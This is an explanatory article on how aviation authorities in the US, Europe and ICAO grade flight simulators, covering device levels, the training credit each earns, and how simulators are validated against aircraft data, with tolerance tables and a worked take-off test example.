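# Flight simulator qualification levels and the credit regulators give for fidelity

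## What simulator qualification is and who decides it

In flight simulator qualification, an aviation authority tests a simulator against the aircraft it represents and gives it a grade. The grade determines how much of a pilot's training and testing may take place in the simulator rather than the aircraft. Authorities call any device that has passed this evaluation a flight simulation training device (FSTD). The most elaborate kind is the full flight simulator (FFS), an enclosed replica of one aircraft type's cockpit with a motion platform and a simulated outside view. Its grades run from Level A to Level D, the highest.

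At the upper qualification levels, a simulator can replace the real aircraft for an entire course. An airline pilot moving from one jet to another needs a new type rating, the authorisation to fly a particular model of larger or more complex aircraft. The training normally ends with base training, which Airbus' *Type Rating* describes as a session of take-offs and landings in the aeroplane. European rules also allow a zero flight time course, which replaces that session with further simulator work for pilots with enough experience. *Experience requirements and prerequisites for the issue of class or type ratings*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires 500 hours or 100 route sectors on comparable airliners if the simulator is Level D, and 1,500 hours or 250 sectors if it is Level C.

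The pilot then passes a skill test and has 21 days to make six more take-offs and landings in a simulator under an instructor's supervision. The pilot must normally start line flying (ordinary airline service) under supervision within the same 21 days, according to the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.220 Operator conversion training and checking*, a copy of the EU rule. The pilot's first take-off in the real aircraft can therefore have passengers on board, with a supervisor in the cockpit whom the airline has nominated and trained.

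### Why authorities allow it

*Advanced Simulation* (1980) sets out the reasons most fully. In this rule, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened the way for airlines to move nearly all of this training out of the aircraft. One reason was danger. US airlines had had 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal. The FAA did not compare that count with the number of training flights, so it gives no accident rate, but all of these accidents happened on flights made only for practice. Another reason was cost. The agency estimated that full use of advanced simulators would save more than 73 million gallons of fuel a year, worth about $67 million at the time, and a further $25 million in operating costs.

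The remaining reason is that a simulator can let pilots practise situations too dangerous to create in an aeroplane. No instructor will seek out windshear (a sudden change of wind speed or direction) close to the ground, or burst a tyre on landing, to test a trainee. Yet when the FAA reviewed US accident statistics, it concluded that airline crews mostly had accidents because they mishandled an abnormal situation, and seldom because they could not fly a particular manoeuvre. Training in the aeroplane had always avoided such situations, and the older simulators, built to reproduce the aeroplane syllabus, could not present thunderstorms or icy runways either. On this argument, the simulator is a better place than the aeroplane to learn part of the job.

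One commenter objected that the FAA had not shown that the change would maintain safety. The agency cited two operational studies and NASA's Moon landings, which astronauts had made without having flown the craft before. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Apollo commanders had also practised landings in a free-flying training vehicle. The FAA kept one safeguard outside the simulator by still requiring a company check pilot to act as pilot in command on a new captain's first line flights. Supervised line flying serves a similar purpose in Europe today.

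### Qualifying the device, approving the course, crediting the pilot

A Level D grade does not by itself excuse anyone from flying the aircraft. Talk of an "approved simulator" tends to run together three decisions. An authority qualifies the device when it finds that the device meets the technical standard for its grade. It approves the course when it accepts the programme of instruction in which the device will serve. It credits the pilot when it lets work done in the simulator count in place of work in the aircraft. (EU law uses "credit" more broadly, for the recognition of any prior experience or qualifications.)

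In the United States, the FAA makes all three decisions, through different people. Under *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), the federal aviation regulations for these devices, the National Simulator Program Manager evaluates the device and issues a Statement of Qualification. The statement names the aircraft and its configuration, the level, and any tasks that the qualification leaves out. A separate official, the Training Program Approval Authority, is responsible for the course. An applicant for qualification must ask this official to send the Program Manager a letter of concurrence.

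The FAA's *Aircraft Flight Simulator Use in Pilot Training, Testing, and Checking* (1996) created a new class of certificated training centre. In that rule, the FAA decided against a national office to standardise simulator training, partly for reasons of economy. Local offices instead approve the centres' courses under national guidance.

The pilot's credit comes under a separate set of rules, Part 61, which governs pilot certificates. Under the current text of the eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* (2026), that credit depends on the pilot's experience as well as the simulator, so it has to be decided separately from the simulator's qualification. For example, two pilots might pass the whole practical test for a jet type rating in the same Level C simulator, on the same approved course. If one already holds an unrestricted rating on another jet of the same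 class, that pilot receives the new rating without restriction. If the other has none of the experience on the FAA's list, that pilot must either repeat five basic tasks in the aircraft, including a normal take-off and landing, or accept a certificate that bars the holder from commanding the type until they complete 25 hours of supervised flying.

The European Union divides the work among more bodies. The Commission makes the law, EASA writes the technical standards, and a "competent authority" applies them to each device. For most devices inside the EU, that authority is the national regulator. According to EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, EASA can take the role outside the member states' territories. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2011), the competent authority tests the device, checks the organisation that operates it, and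 issues a qualification certificate with no expiry date. A national regulator can depart from the common standard by setting special conditions for a device, but it must notify EASA and supply a safety assessment showing that the result is equally safe.

The competent authority approves the organisation that runs a training course and then oversees its teaching standards, where appropriate by sampling training flights with students aboard. The pilot's licensing authority enters the rating on the licence. EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required* requires the pilot to first complete a course at an approved organisation and pass a theory examination and a skill test. For an aircraft that needs two pilots, the theory examination has at least 100 multiple-choice questions.

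### What the device's operator must do

Authorities visit a simulator only occasionally, so its operator does most of the work of keeping it true to the aircraft. In the United States, each device has exactly one sponsor, normally an airline, pilot school or training centre that holds an FAA certificate. The sponsor stays responsible for the device even when a contractor maintains it. Before the first evaluation, a pilot qualified on the aircraft, or on a similar one if the type is new, must fly all the tasks relevant to the level. A named employee of the sponsor then signs a statement that the device represents the aircraft within its normal operating range. From then on, the sponsor must run a quality management system, repeat the objective tests every year, keep a log of faults, open the device to inspection, and post the Statement of Qualification in or beside the device.

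The sponsor must also actually use simulators. The FAA first proposed a minimum of 600 hours' use a year. After objections, the FAA (2006) instead required a single use in an approved programme or, for a sponsor's additional devices, a yearly statement from a suitably qualified pilot that the simulator still flies like the aircraft.

European operators have similar duties. They must run the full set of qualification tests over each twelve-month period, keep the dated results, and control every change to hardware and software. The competent authority normally also evaluates the device each year.

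### What fidelity means

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches what it represents, judged for a stated feature and use, so a simulator has no single level of fidelity. Its control forces may match the aircraft's almost exactly while its simulation of a wet runway is only approximate. Whether that approximation is good enough depends on what the pilot is there to learn.

Commenters on the 1980 rule pushed the FAA to separate physical resemblance from usefulness for training. A pilot can learn to stop on ice, for example, even if the simulator doesn't reproduce the ice at any particular airport. One commenter asked how exactly a simulator had to reproduce real operating conditions. An exact reproduction of slippery runways would have required flight-test data for every type of surface and every contaminant. The FAA instead accepted "representative" programming, which took stopping distances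 measured on a dry runway and adjusted them by other methods to give a believable wet or icy one.

The FAA was much stricter about the timing of cues. A lag of a fraction of a second can harm training more than an invented runway can. In an aeroplane, the pilot's body moves before the view through the window changes. A simulator that changes the view first gives a false cue, and the pilot may learn to respond to it. The FAA therefore required the motion system to respond before the picture, and the timing of both to stay close to the aircraft's own.

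A simulator's usefulness depends partly on the people using it. The FAA warned in 1980 that even the best simulator would teach little if the person running the session lacked experience and training, so it set minimum experience requirements for instructors. One commenter argued that pilots grow complacent in any simulator because they know it cannot crash. The FAA replied that almost the opposite was true, since self-esteem, peer pressure and being watched by an employer can put more pressure on a pilot than real flight does. It gave no measurements to support this, and testing the simulator against the aircraft could not settle the disagreement, because it is about pilots' psychology.

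The grading system still relies on how closely a simulator resembles the aircraft. In 2006 the FAA wrote that simulator training works best when the device closely matches the aircraft's performance and handling, and that the amount of training and testing allowed is generally directly proportional to the device's level. When a commenter asked for statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents, the agency replied that its rule did not require anyone to use a simulator instead of an aircraft. The reply was accurate about the rule but did not answer the commenter's question.

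### How the rules developed

The FAA gave credit for simulator use before it had a full set of qualification levels. It first acknowledged the value of simulators in 1954, when it let airlines use them for all but four manoeuvres of the pilot's proficiency check. Visual displays reached the market in the late 1960s, and in December 1973 the agency allowed more training in simulators that had them. This change cut the time a pilot had to fly in the aeroplane for an airline transport pilot certificate to about an hour and a half.

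The 1980 rule organized these piecemeal permissions into three phases, each requiring a more capable simulator and giving wider credit. It set them out in a new Appendix H to Part 121, the regulations for large US airlines. At Phase III an airline could do everything in the simulator except training on a stationary aircraft, the final check on the line and the supervised flights in service. To encourage airlines to upgrade, an interim Phase IIA gave them some of the Phase II credit at once, with simpler simulators, if they committed to upgrading those simulators within three and a half years. An airline that missed its own schedule for even one simulator would lose Phase IIA training for the whole fleet. When a commenter called this too sweeping, the FAA answered that such an airline would have kept the savings without providing the better training they were meant to pay for.

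Phases I, II and III later became Levels B, C and D, with Level A below them, and the FAA's *Advanced Simulation Plan Revisions* (1996) updated the wording of Appendix H. But Appendix H applied only to Part 121 airlines, so other operators needed individual exemptions, each with slightly different conditions, and much of the technical detail was in advisory circulars. In 2006 the FAA adopted Part 60, which gathered the standards into one binding regulation for everyone. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2008) brought the standards closer to international practice. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) then added standards for full stalls, recovery from upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. Earlier simulators could often display these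 events without good data behind them.

Europe's grades are similar but developed differently. The Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of national regulators, wrote common simulator standards called JAR-STD, which each member country applied under its own law. After EASA took over the association's work, the EU set out the duties of authorities and simulator operators in a binding regulation in 2012. EASA issued the technical standards separately that year as certification specifications, CS-FSTD(A) for aeroplanes and CS-FSTD(H) for helicopters.

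Simulators and pilots both move between countries, and repeating an evaluation in each one is expensive. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, therefore publishes a manual of common criteria, Doc 9625, which national authorities may choose to adopt. Its early editions described simulators much as regulators did, by the equipment each grade should have. For the third edition, published in 2009, an international working group first listed the tasks that pilots must learn for each licence or rating. It then decided how faithful each feature of a device had to be for each task, and grouped the results into seven standard types of device.

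Regulators still kept their existing device families. Europe will replace its levels with a graded list of features from 30 April 2028, while the United States is keeping its levels. The table lists the aeroplane device families now in use, from simplest to most capable. Devices in the same row are not legally equivalent. The FAA authorises aviation training devices by letter, outside Part 60.

| Family | United States | European Union |
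|---|---|---|
| Basic trainers | Aviation training device (ATD), basic or advanced | Basic instrument training device (BITD) |
| Procedures trainers | No separate family | Flight and navigation procedures trainer (FNPT), I and II |
| Flight training devices (FTD) | Levels 4 to 7 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Full flight simulators (FFS) | Levels A to D | Levels A to D |

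## Choosing a device level

By the time the FAA replaced its phases with the letters A to D, operators had stopped upgrading their simulators step by step and tended to buy whichever level suited them. An operator choosing a device today identifies the task it has to train, finds the lowest level on which the authority allows that task, and then considers what the next level up would add.

In the United States, the lowest device level allowed for a task depends on two sets of rules. Part 60 has tables of the tasks a device must be able to perform at each level, and the rules for pilots and airlines set their own minimum levels. For example, a pilot can take almost the whole type-rating test for a powered-lift aircraft, such as a tiltrotor, in a simulator. Under the rule in the eCFR, the simulator must normally be Level C or higher and the pilot must already have 500 hours in the type. Airlines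 must also teach recovery from a bounced landing at Level C or above. The FAA dropped a plan to write bounced-landing standards for a lower-level device because no airline could have used it for that training.

### Aviation training devices and flight training devices

The simplest US trainers are aviation training devices (ATDs). *The A to Z of ATDs*, by the manufacturer Redbird, describes them as by far the most common choice for training private and other non-airline pilots. An ATD's manufacturer must give every operator a copy of the FAA's approval letter, with a guide to the aircraft configurations the device may represent. An advanced ATD must meet the basic standard and add a more realistic cockpit, an outside view and a separate instructor's station. The FAA's guidance on using ATDs (2018) excludes practical tests, type ratings and any training specific to one aircraft type, so neither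 class helps an airline pilot switch to another type of jet.

Flight training devices (FTDs) come next. Their levels start at 4 because in 2008 the FAA moved the old Levels 1 to 3 into the new ATD classes, along with trainers that ran on personal computers. The table below lists the FAA's requirements for the remaining levels. Response delay is how much later than the real aircraft the device may react to the pilot's controls.

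| Feature | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Open or enclosed | Open or enclosed | Enclosed replica | Enclosed replica |
| Flight model | None | Generic | Specific to the aircraft | Specific, with ground effect and icing |
| Control forces | None | Correct for an approach | Correct throughout flight | Also matches the feel measured in the aircraft |
| Aircraft systems | At least one | At least one, plus flight and navigation controls | All that apply | All that apply |
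| Outside view | Optional | Optional | Optional | 176° by 36° |
| Response delay | No limit | 300 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms for instruments, 120 ms for the view |
| Sound | None | None | Significant cockpit sounds | Adds weather, engine, landing gear and crash sounds |
| Motion | None required | None required | None required | None required |

A Level 4 device is for learning where the cockpit controls are and what they do. Its switches may all be pictures on a touchscreen, and it only has to distinguish between being on the ground and in the air. A trainee can run through a checklist, start an engine or work the fuel system if the device includes the relevant system. It generally cannot be used for any in-flight manoeuvre.

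A trainee can fly a Level 5 device. Its main controls must be physical and precise enough for flying an instrument approach by hand, but the control forces need to be correct only at approach speed and in the approach configuration. The flight model is generic, so the device need not reproduce the handling of a particular aircraft. Every Level 5 device must support departures and steep turns, while other flying tasks depend on what the manufacturer has included.

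A Level 6 device simulates a specific aircraft. The flight model must respond to changes in weight and balance, all the systems must work, and the control forces must match the aircraft's at every speed. Pilots can use it to practise holding patterns, instrument approaches, engine failures in flight and emergency descents. They cannot use it to learn take-offs or landings, because it is not required to have an outside view and, as the FAA noted in 2016, the standard does not validate most of its behaviour on the ground.

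An operator may add a visual system or a motion platform to a lower-level device. Any visual system at Levels 4 to 6 must provide a field of view of at least 24 degrees horizontally and 18 degrees vertically. If the operator of a Level 6 device wants extra training credit for the visual system, the FAA requires that system to meet the standard for a Level A full flight simulator, with some allowance for simpler displays.

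### Full flight simulators

Every full flight simulator has a replica cockpit, motion, an outside view, working aircraft systems and a flight model that accounts for weight, balance, thrust and drag. The FAA separates the four levels mainly by the features in the next table. A three-axis platform pitches, rolls and moves up and down. A six-axis platform also turns left and right, slides sideways and moves forwards and backwards.

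| Feature | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Three axes | Three axes | Six axes | Six axes |
| Outside view | 45° by 30° for each pilot | 45° by 30° for each pilot | 176° by 36°, continuous | 176° by 36°, continuous |
| Response delay | 300 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms for motion and instruments, 120 ms for the view | Same as Level C |
| Behaviour on or near the ground | Turns on the runway and basic control after landing | Adds ground effect, tyre and landing-gear forces, braking and reverse thrust | Adds gusting crosswinds and six runway conditions | Adds finer modelling of ground effect |
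| Control feel | Forces and travel match the aircraft | Same as Level A | Also matches recordings of how the aircraft's controls move when disturbed | Same as Level C |
| Vibration | General motion cues | Adds runway rumble, touchdown bumps and buffet | Adds turbulence and burst tyres | Adds characteristic vibrations, which evaluators compare with aircraft data |
| Sound | Sounds caused by the pilot's actions | Same as Level A | Adds rain, wipers, engine, landing gear and crash sounds | Evaluators compare loudness and frequency with recordings from the aircraft |

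Level B differs from Level A mostly in how it simulates the aeroplane near and on the ground. Close to a runway, the air beneath the wing changes an aeroplane's lift, drag and tendency to pitch. Pilots call this ground effect. A Level A flight model may ignore it, but a Level B model must include it, along with the forces on the tyres and landing gear at touchdown. Level B's visual display must also let the pilot judge how fast the aeroplane is sinking.

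Level C adds more than any other step. Besides the extra motion and the wider view, the simulator must show daylight and dusk as well as night, and reproduce windshear, ice on the wings, overheated brakes and patchy ice on the runway. The view must be collimated, meaning that optics make the picture appear far away, as a real horizon does. Level C is also the lowest level at which an operator can qualify a simulator for full stalls, though this is optional.

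Level D refines what Level C already has. Its flight model must account for airframe bending in flight, high-speed effects at altitude, and forces that build up unevenly as the aircraft slips sideways. In an FAA example, a simulator that applies for Level D but fails only the sound test qualifies at Level C instead.

The FAA lists exactly the same tasks for Level C and Level D, so the reason to choose Level D has to be its closer resemblance to the aircraft or the credit a pilot can earn. Europe's zero flight time course, for example, accepts pilots with less previous experience if the simulator is Level D.

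Some of the figures that separate the levels were negotiated. In its 2016 rulemaking, the FAA proposed cutting the permitted delay at Levels C and D from 150 milliseconds to 100. Airlines and manufacturers objected that there was no evidence that crews learned better with delays below 150 milliseconds. The FAA agreed that the training benefit was hard to measure, but cited research showing that delay can significantly affect how pilots perform. It then reviewed test results from 18 simulators it had first evaluated within the previous ten years. Eight would have met a 100-millisecond limit, and fifteen would have passed if the limit for the visual system were 120 milliseconds. The FAA adopted the looser standard, which ICAO had also chosen in the meantime.

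The FAA proposed widening the required field of view to 200 degrees. An airline trade association estimated that this would add 20 to 30 per cent to the cost of a visual system, and the FAA dropped the proposal because it had little evidence of a measurable safety benefit. It kept the existing minimum of 176 degrees, which people in the industry call 180. Such limits are useful for sorting devices, but nobody has shown that training suddenly improves when a simulator crosses one of them.

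### Following one task through the table

Suppose an airline must teach pilots new to a jet how to land it, including in a crosswind. In the FAA's current table of tasks, Level A has no entry for normal and crosswind landings. Level B has an "R", which allows the task only in continuing qualification training, the recurrent practice of already-qualified pilots. Levels C and D allow it without restriction. Level C is therefore the lowest level the airline can use for this training.

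The FAA does not explain the entries, but the technical requirements suggest the reasons. In the last seconds before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, judging when to do so from how the runway looks and how the aeroplane responds. A Level A simulator does not have to reproduce the effect of the ground on the wing, show enough visual depth to judge the rate of descent, or model the forces on the landing gear at touchdown. A trainee could therefore learn to land perfectly in the simulator with timing that would be wrong in the aeroplane.

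Level B corrects all three of these faults, but its platform still does not have to move sideways. The FAA dropped a proposed requirement for gusting crosswinds at Level B for this reason, writing that a realistic and dynamic gust scenario would benefit from side-force cues. The narrow view and the longer delay probably matter as well. An experienced pilot can make up for missing cues from memory of the aircraft, which a newcomer doesn't have. This would explain why the FAA allows Level B for recurrent practice and not for a first course, although the agency does not say so in the table.

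Moving from Level A to Level B adds seven tasks, marked "R" because they are allowed only in recurrent training: taxiing, normal take-offs and every kind of completed landing on the list. Level C removes that restriction and adds full stalls and recovery from extreme attitudes. Level B might therefore be enough for landing training at an airline that trains only its existing pilots, but not at one that takes on pilots new to the type.

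Under the table, even a Level A simulator must handle some manoeuvres near the runway, including rejected take-offs, instrument approaches with an engine out, and rejected landings, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. A training centre that taught only instrument procedures and emergencies could do most of its training at Level A.

### Level 7: a strong flight model without motion

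Until 2016, the FAA's device levels for airplanes were fairly easy to tell apart. *Qualification Performance Standards for Airplane Flight Training Devices* stopped at Level 6, and any device that convincingly reproduced a runway and a landing was a full flight simulator with a motion platform. The 2016 rule added a Level 7 for airplanes, modelled on one of the seven standard types in ICAO's manual. The FAA had had a Level 7 for helicopters since 2008.

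A Level 7 device meets many of the same requirements as a Level C or D simulator. It has the same width of view, the same limits on delay, the six runway conditions, the burst tyres and the aerodynamic refinements that distinguish Level D from Level C. But its picture does not have to be collimated, and it needs no motion system. Evaluators judge its sound by ear.

In the FAA's table for FTDs, landings at Level 7 carry a "t", which means a pilot can use the device for introductory or recurrent training in landing but not for proficiency tests or checks. The same mark applies to 13 tasks, including taxiing, most take-offs, engine-out approaches and recovery from windshear.

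Which device ranks higher depends on the task. For landings, a Level 7 device ranks above a Level A simulator, which cannot be used for them at all. It arguably ranks above Level B too, since a newcomer can begin learning to land in it. For an instrument approach with one engine out, Level A ranks higher because its table has no restriction, while Level 7 can be used only for training.

Lack of motion also limits which aircraft a Level 7 device can represent for some tasks. In certain aircraft, the first sign of an approaching stall is airframe shaking, which a device without motion cannot reproduce. The FAA allows approaches to the stall in an FTD only if the aircraft gives some other warning first. Similarly, it allows windshear training at Level 7 only if the aircraft has an artificial stall warning that comes before the shaking.

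Boeing objected to the new Level 7 during the rulemaking. It pointed out that the requirements exceeded those for Levels A and B, and argued that the device would earn no additional training credit and bring the industry no benefit. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, asked that the licensing rules give the device credit. The FAA answered that Level 7 could handle several tasks that Levels A and B could not, but conceded that its standards did not determine how much credit an operator should receive. The agency was still reviewing its training guidance when it created the level, so a buyer could learn what the device could do before learning how much training credit it would earn.

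The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, accepted some use of fixed devices but feared that operators would use them in place of more realistic training with motion. It wanted pilots to practice extensively in a simulator with six-axis motion before taking all final evaluations in one. The FAA said it shared the concern about final evaluations. It rewrote the table to separate introducing a task from training a pilot to proficiency, following ICAO's idea that pilots could start learning many tasks in a fixed device and finish in a moving one.

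That division is a sensible precaution, but the FAA supported it with the judgement of ICAO's working group and cited no measurements of how well pilots performed after training in each kind of device. If motion adds little for a given task, the "t" is stricter than necessary. If early practice without motion teaches habits that pilots must later unlearn, the "t" is too lenient, because it restricts only the device in which they finish training.

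### European devices and misleading labels

The second issue of CS-FSTD(A) governs European aeroplane devices until April 2028. Under it, a basic instrument training device (BITD) represents the pilot's station of a class of aeroplanes and is used to teach instrument flight procedures. Its instruments may be images on a screen, and its controls may be spring-loaded. A flight and navigation procedures trainer (FNPT) represents a fuller cockpit, of one aeroplane or a class, with systems that appear to work as they would in flight. FNPT II adds an outside view, and one version is equipped for training two pilots to work as a crew.

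European FTDs reproduce a particular aircraft type. Level 1 requires at least one complete system, while Level 2 requires all applicable systems and an enclosed cockpit. Neither needs motion or an outside view. European full flight simulators progress in much the same way as the American ones. Level C adds six-axis motion and the wide view, and Level D adds the closest match of sound and vibration.

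FTD level numbers are the easiest to misread because Europe and the United States use different scales. Level 2 is the highest European FTD level and resembles the American Level 6. In the United States, Level 2 was among the simpler trainers that the FAA reclassified as ATDs in 2008, so someone who reads a European Level 2 certificate on the American scale would badly underrate the device. The American Level 7 has no direct equivalent among European FTDs because neither European level requires an outside view.

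The letter levels are safer to compare internationally, especially the highest ones. Between 1995 and 2008, the FAA counted more than 250 devices whose operators had volunteered to meet newer international or European standards instead of the older American ones. Levels A and B are harder to compare because ICAO's current manual has no equivalent to either.

Even within one country, the same level letter can stand for different standards. The FAA lets simulators it qualified before 31 May 2016 keep their original standard, apart from special requirements for certain tasks. A Level D simulator qualified in 2010 may therefore respond more slowly than a new one is allowed to. An operator renting time in it should check the tasks on its Statement of Qualification as well as the letter.

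## Testing the simulator against the aircraft

An operator must prove that its simulator meets the level it has chosen. Engineers compare the simulator's behaviour with recordings from the real aircraft, and pilots fly it to judge whether the whole device behaves like the aircraft. The operator or its agent puts the results in a qualification test guide (QTG), alongside the aircraft data and the permitted tolerances. Within ten working days of accepting the guide as complete, the FAA normally sets a date for its own evaluation.

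European authorities also use a QTG, but their technical standard is about to change. EASA published the new specification, *CS-FSTD* (2026), on 15 July. The tests and figures below are the American ones for aeroplane full flight simulators.

### Collecting data on the aircraft

Validation data record how the real aircraft behaves. The FAA requires them to include the manufacturer's flight-test data and any relevant data that emerged after the design was approved, for example because a later safety order changed how the aircraft handles.

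To collect the data, a test crew follows a written plan in an instrumented aircraft. For each manoeuvre, the plan gives the control inputs, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, its condition at the start, and the quantities to record. Engineers need all of this to recreate the flight in the simulator. If the crew recorded a take-off but not the wind, engineers couldn't tell whether a short ground run came from strong engines or a headwind.

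Most tests need a time history, a continuous recording of how each quantity changed. For some tests of steady flight, a snapshot is enough if the aircraft was steady from four seconds before the snapshot until one second after it. The supplier may correct a known calibration error if the qualification test guide (QTG) explains how, but may not otherwise adjust the data.

Organisations other than the manufacturer may also carry out flight tests. The FAA has refused some of their results because inexperienced teams often submit data that are irrelevant, wrongly marked or poorly justified. It advises newcomers to discuss their plan with the agency before they fly.

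Level A and B simulators need fewer features, and operators can also use weaker evidence to validate them, gathered by much simpler methods. A tester can time a take-off with a stopwatch and runway markers, film the cockpit instruments, and measure control forces with a hand-held gauge. The FAA allows this because experienced modellers' predictions have agreed more and more closely with later flight tests, but it excludes computer-controlled aircraft.

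Crews often start training several months before a new aircraft type enters service, but the manufacturer's final data usually arrive well afterwards. The FAA can therefore grant an interim qualification based on predicted data that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of flight tests. The manufacturer should also show that its prediction method has worked before, for instance by comparing its predictions for an earlier model with that model's final data. Interim qualification normally ends after two years.

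### When the manufacturer also supplies the model

Some flight tests are too dangerous, too expensive or technically impractical. Manufacturers can replace some of the missing data with results from an engineering simulator, which they use to develop the aircraft. The simulator must have a cockpit, controls for flying by hand and an outside view, and its original flight model must have matched flight tests. The FAA accepts its results mainly for small changes to an aircraft whose model has already been shown to match, and must have the chance to audit the simulator first.

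A manufacturer can extrapolate from existing data only within limits. If it offers the same type of engine with a thrust rating at least 5 per cent above the highest that flight tests have validated, the FAA normally requires selected flight tests at the new rating. The same applies to a rating at least 15 per cent below the lowest validated one.

A document called the validation data roadmap records where the data for each test came from and explains any gaps. In the FAA's sample roadmap, the test of a normal take-off uses flight-test data. The test of a sudden engine failure just after take-off uses data from the engineering simulator, with a note that no flight-test data are available. Anyone reading the QTG can then see whether each result shows a match with the aircraft or with another simulation.

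The aircraft's manufacturer often supplies both the flight model and the data for checking it. If the reference data come from the manufacturer's engineering simulator, the test compares two copies of the same model. The FAA acknowledges this and expects the results to be "essentially" similar, so it generally allows only 40 per cent of the usual tolerance. A 3-knot airspeed tolerance, for example, becomes 1.2 knots. A close match shows that the simulator's builder installed the model correctly, but the test cannot detect a mistake in the model because both copies would contain it.

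Flight-test data give a stronger check because they can show where the model is wrong about the aircraft, but the check is not fully independent. The manufacturer runs the test flights and is also expected to revise its model where it differs from the flight data. By the time a simulator builder receives the model, the manufacturer may already have fitted it to the recordings that the QTG will use as a reference.

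The FAA can refuse data or demand more, including new flight tests, and an operator can commission flight tests of its own. Relying mainly on the manufacturer's data still makes sense, because nobody else has tested the aircraft as thoroughly. But anything the manufacturer has overlooked about its aircraft will probably be missing from the Qualification Test Guide (QTG) too.

### Running the tests

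For each test, an engineer sets the simulator to the weight, balance, configuration and weather of the flight test, then feeds in the control inputs the test pilot used. The engineer plots the simulator's response over the aircraft's and checks whether each variable stays within its tolerance. At Levels C and D, a computer program must be able to run the tests automatically, but an engineer must also be able to run each one by hand.

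The program sometimes feeds in more than the pilot's inputs. For example, if the simulated engine differs from the one on the test aircraft, an engineer may repeat an engine-failure test using the thrust recorded in flight. Any remaining difference must come from another part of the model. The FAA requires the QTG to list every variable that the program drives or holds fixed, so that nobody mistakes a value the engineer supplied for one the simulator predicted.

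The table lists eight of the tests in the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016). Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air.

| Test | What it checks | Permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off run | Time and distance while accelerating to the speed at which the pilot raises the nose | 1.5 seconds or 5% of the time; 61 m or 5% of the distance |
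| Minimum control speed on the ground | How far the aeroplane swerves when an engine fails and the pilot steers with the rudder alone | 1.5 m or 25% of the greatest sideways movement |
| Normal take-off | The path from brake release to 61 m above the ground | 3 knots; 1.5° in pitch and in angle of attack; 6 m in height |
| Normal climb | Climb with all engines working | 3 knots; 0.5 m/s or 5% of the rate of climb |
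| Short-period response | The quick nodding motion after a disturbance in pitch | 1.5° in pitch or 2° per second in pitch rate; 0.1 g |
| Dutch roll (Levels B to D) | A natural oscillation that combines yawing and rolling | 0.5 seconds or 10% of the period, with further limits on how fast it dies away and how roll and sideslip line up |
| Normal landing (Levels B to D) | The last 61 m of descent, until the nosewheel touches down | 3 knots; 1.5° in pitch and in angle of attack; 3 m or 10% of height |
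| Response delay (Levels C and D) | How much later than the aircraft the simulator responds | 100 ms for motion and instruments; 120 ms for the outside view |

The FAA allows these differences because neither flight models nor flight measurements are exact. Where a test has two limits for the same quantity, the operator may normally use the looser one. This favours aircraft with short take-off runs, because the fixed limit of 61 metres is 5 per cent of a 1,220-metre run but about 10 per cent of a 600-metre one.

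The table's loosest limit is for the swerve after an engine failure. When one engine stops on the runway, the other pushes the nose sideways, and below a certain speed the rudder is too weak to hold the aeroplane straight. If the real aircraft swerves by 8 metres, the simulator may swerve by anything from 6 to 10. The FAA does not explain the wide margin, but a likely reason is that the swerve depends heavily on exactly when the engine fails and how the pilot reacts. The FAA does require the simulated engine to fail within 1 knot of the speed at which the engine failed in the flight test.

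At Levels C and D, engineers also test the feel of the controls. In one test, they move a control by a quarter to a half of its travel, let it go, and record how it swings back to rest. The FAA allows a 10 per cent error in the time the control takes to first cross its resting position, then 20 per cent for the next period of the swing and 30 per cent for the one after. The later swings are smaller, so pilots probably notice errors in them less.

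Evaluators use judgement when applying the tolerances. Under the FAA's guidance, a test fails when the results "clearly fall outside" the limits. If a recording contains a brief spike or a gust that the simulator cannot reproduce, the operator must justify the mismatch by showing how related variables compare, since a judgement may not rest on a single variable. This discretion is hard to avoid with real flight data, but it makes the result depend partly on the evaluator.

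The operator may run the tests at the simulator factory if it repeats at least a third of them after installing the device at the training site.

### Measuring the response delay

An engineer measures the simulator's delay by making a sharp control input and recording when the instruments, the motion platform and the outside view each begin to respond. The FAA requires separate tests in pitch, roll and yaw.

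Some of the delay also occurs in many modern aircraft, because their flight-control computers take time to process the pilot's inputs. A simulator should reproduce that time, so engineers subtract it from the total. For example, if a simulator takes 190 milliseconds to move after the pilot pulls the control, and the aircraft's own systems account for 110, the simulator has added 80 and passes. At Levels A and B, the FAA instead counts the whole delay from the moment the control moves.

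The same simulator can give slightly different results each time a test is run. A computer that runs 60 cycles a second reads the controls once per cycle, so an input that arrives just after a reading is not registered until the next cycle. According to the FAA, this alone can change the result by 16.67 milliseconds, a sixth of the limit for motion at Levels C and D. Evaluators do not treat that variation as a failure.

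The same test checks that the platform starts to move before the display finishes drawing the first image that shows the change. Engineers run it with both daytime and night-time scenes because a visual system may work at different speeds in each.

### One test from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. A twin-engined jet takes 35.0 seconds and 1,400 metres to accelerate from a standstill to 146 knots, the speed at which the pilot raises the nose. The looser limit for both quantities is 5 per cent, so the simulator's time may differ from the aircraft's by up to 1.75 seconds and its distance by up to 70 metres.

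| | Aircraft | Permitted range | Simulator, first run | After tuning | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35.0 s | 33.25 to 36.75 s | 36.2 s (pass) | 35.0 s (pass) | 35.3 s (pass) |
| Distance | 1,400 m | 1,330 to 1,470 m | 1,490 m (fail) | 1,435 m (pass) | 1,420 m (pass) |

On the first run, the simulator meets the time requirement but uses 20 metres too much runway. The plot of speed against time shows that the simulated jet accelerates slightly too fast at first and then too slowly as it approaches 146 knots. It therefore spends more of the run at high speed and covers more ground.

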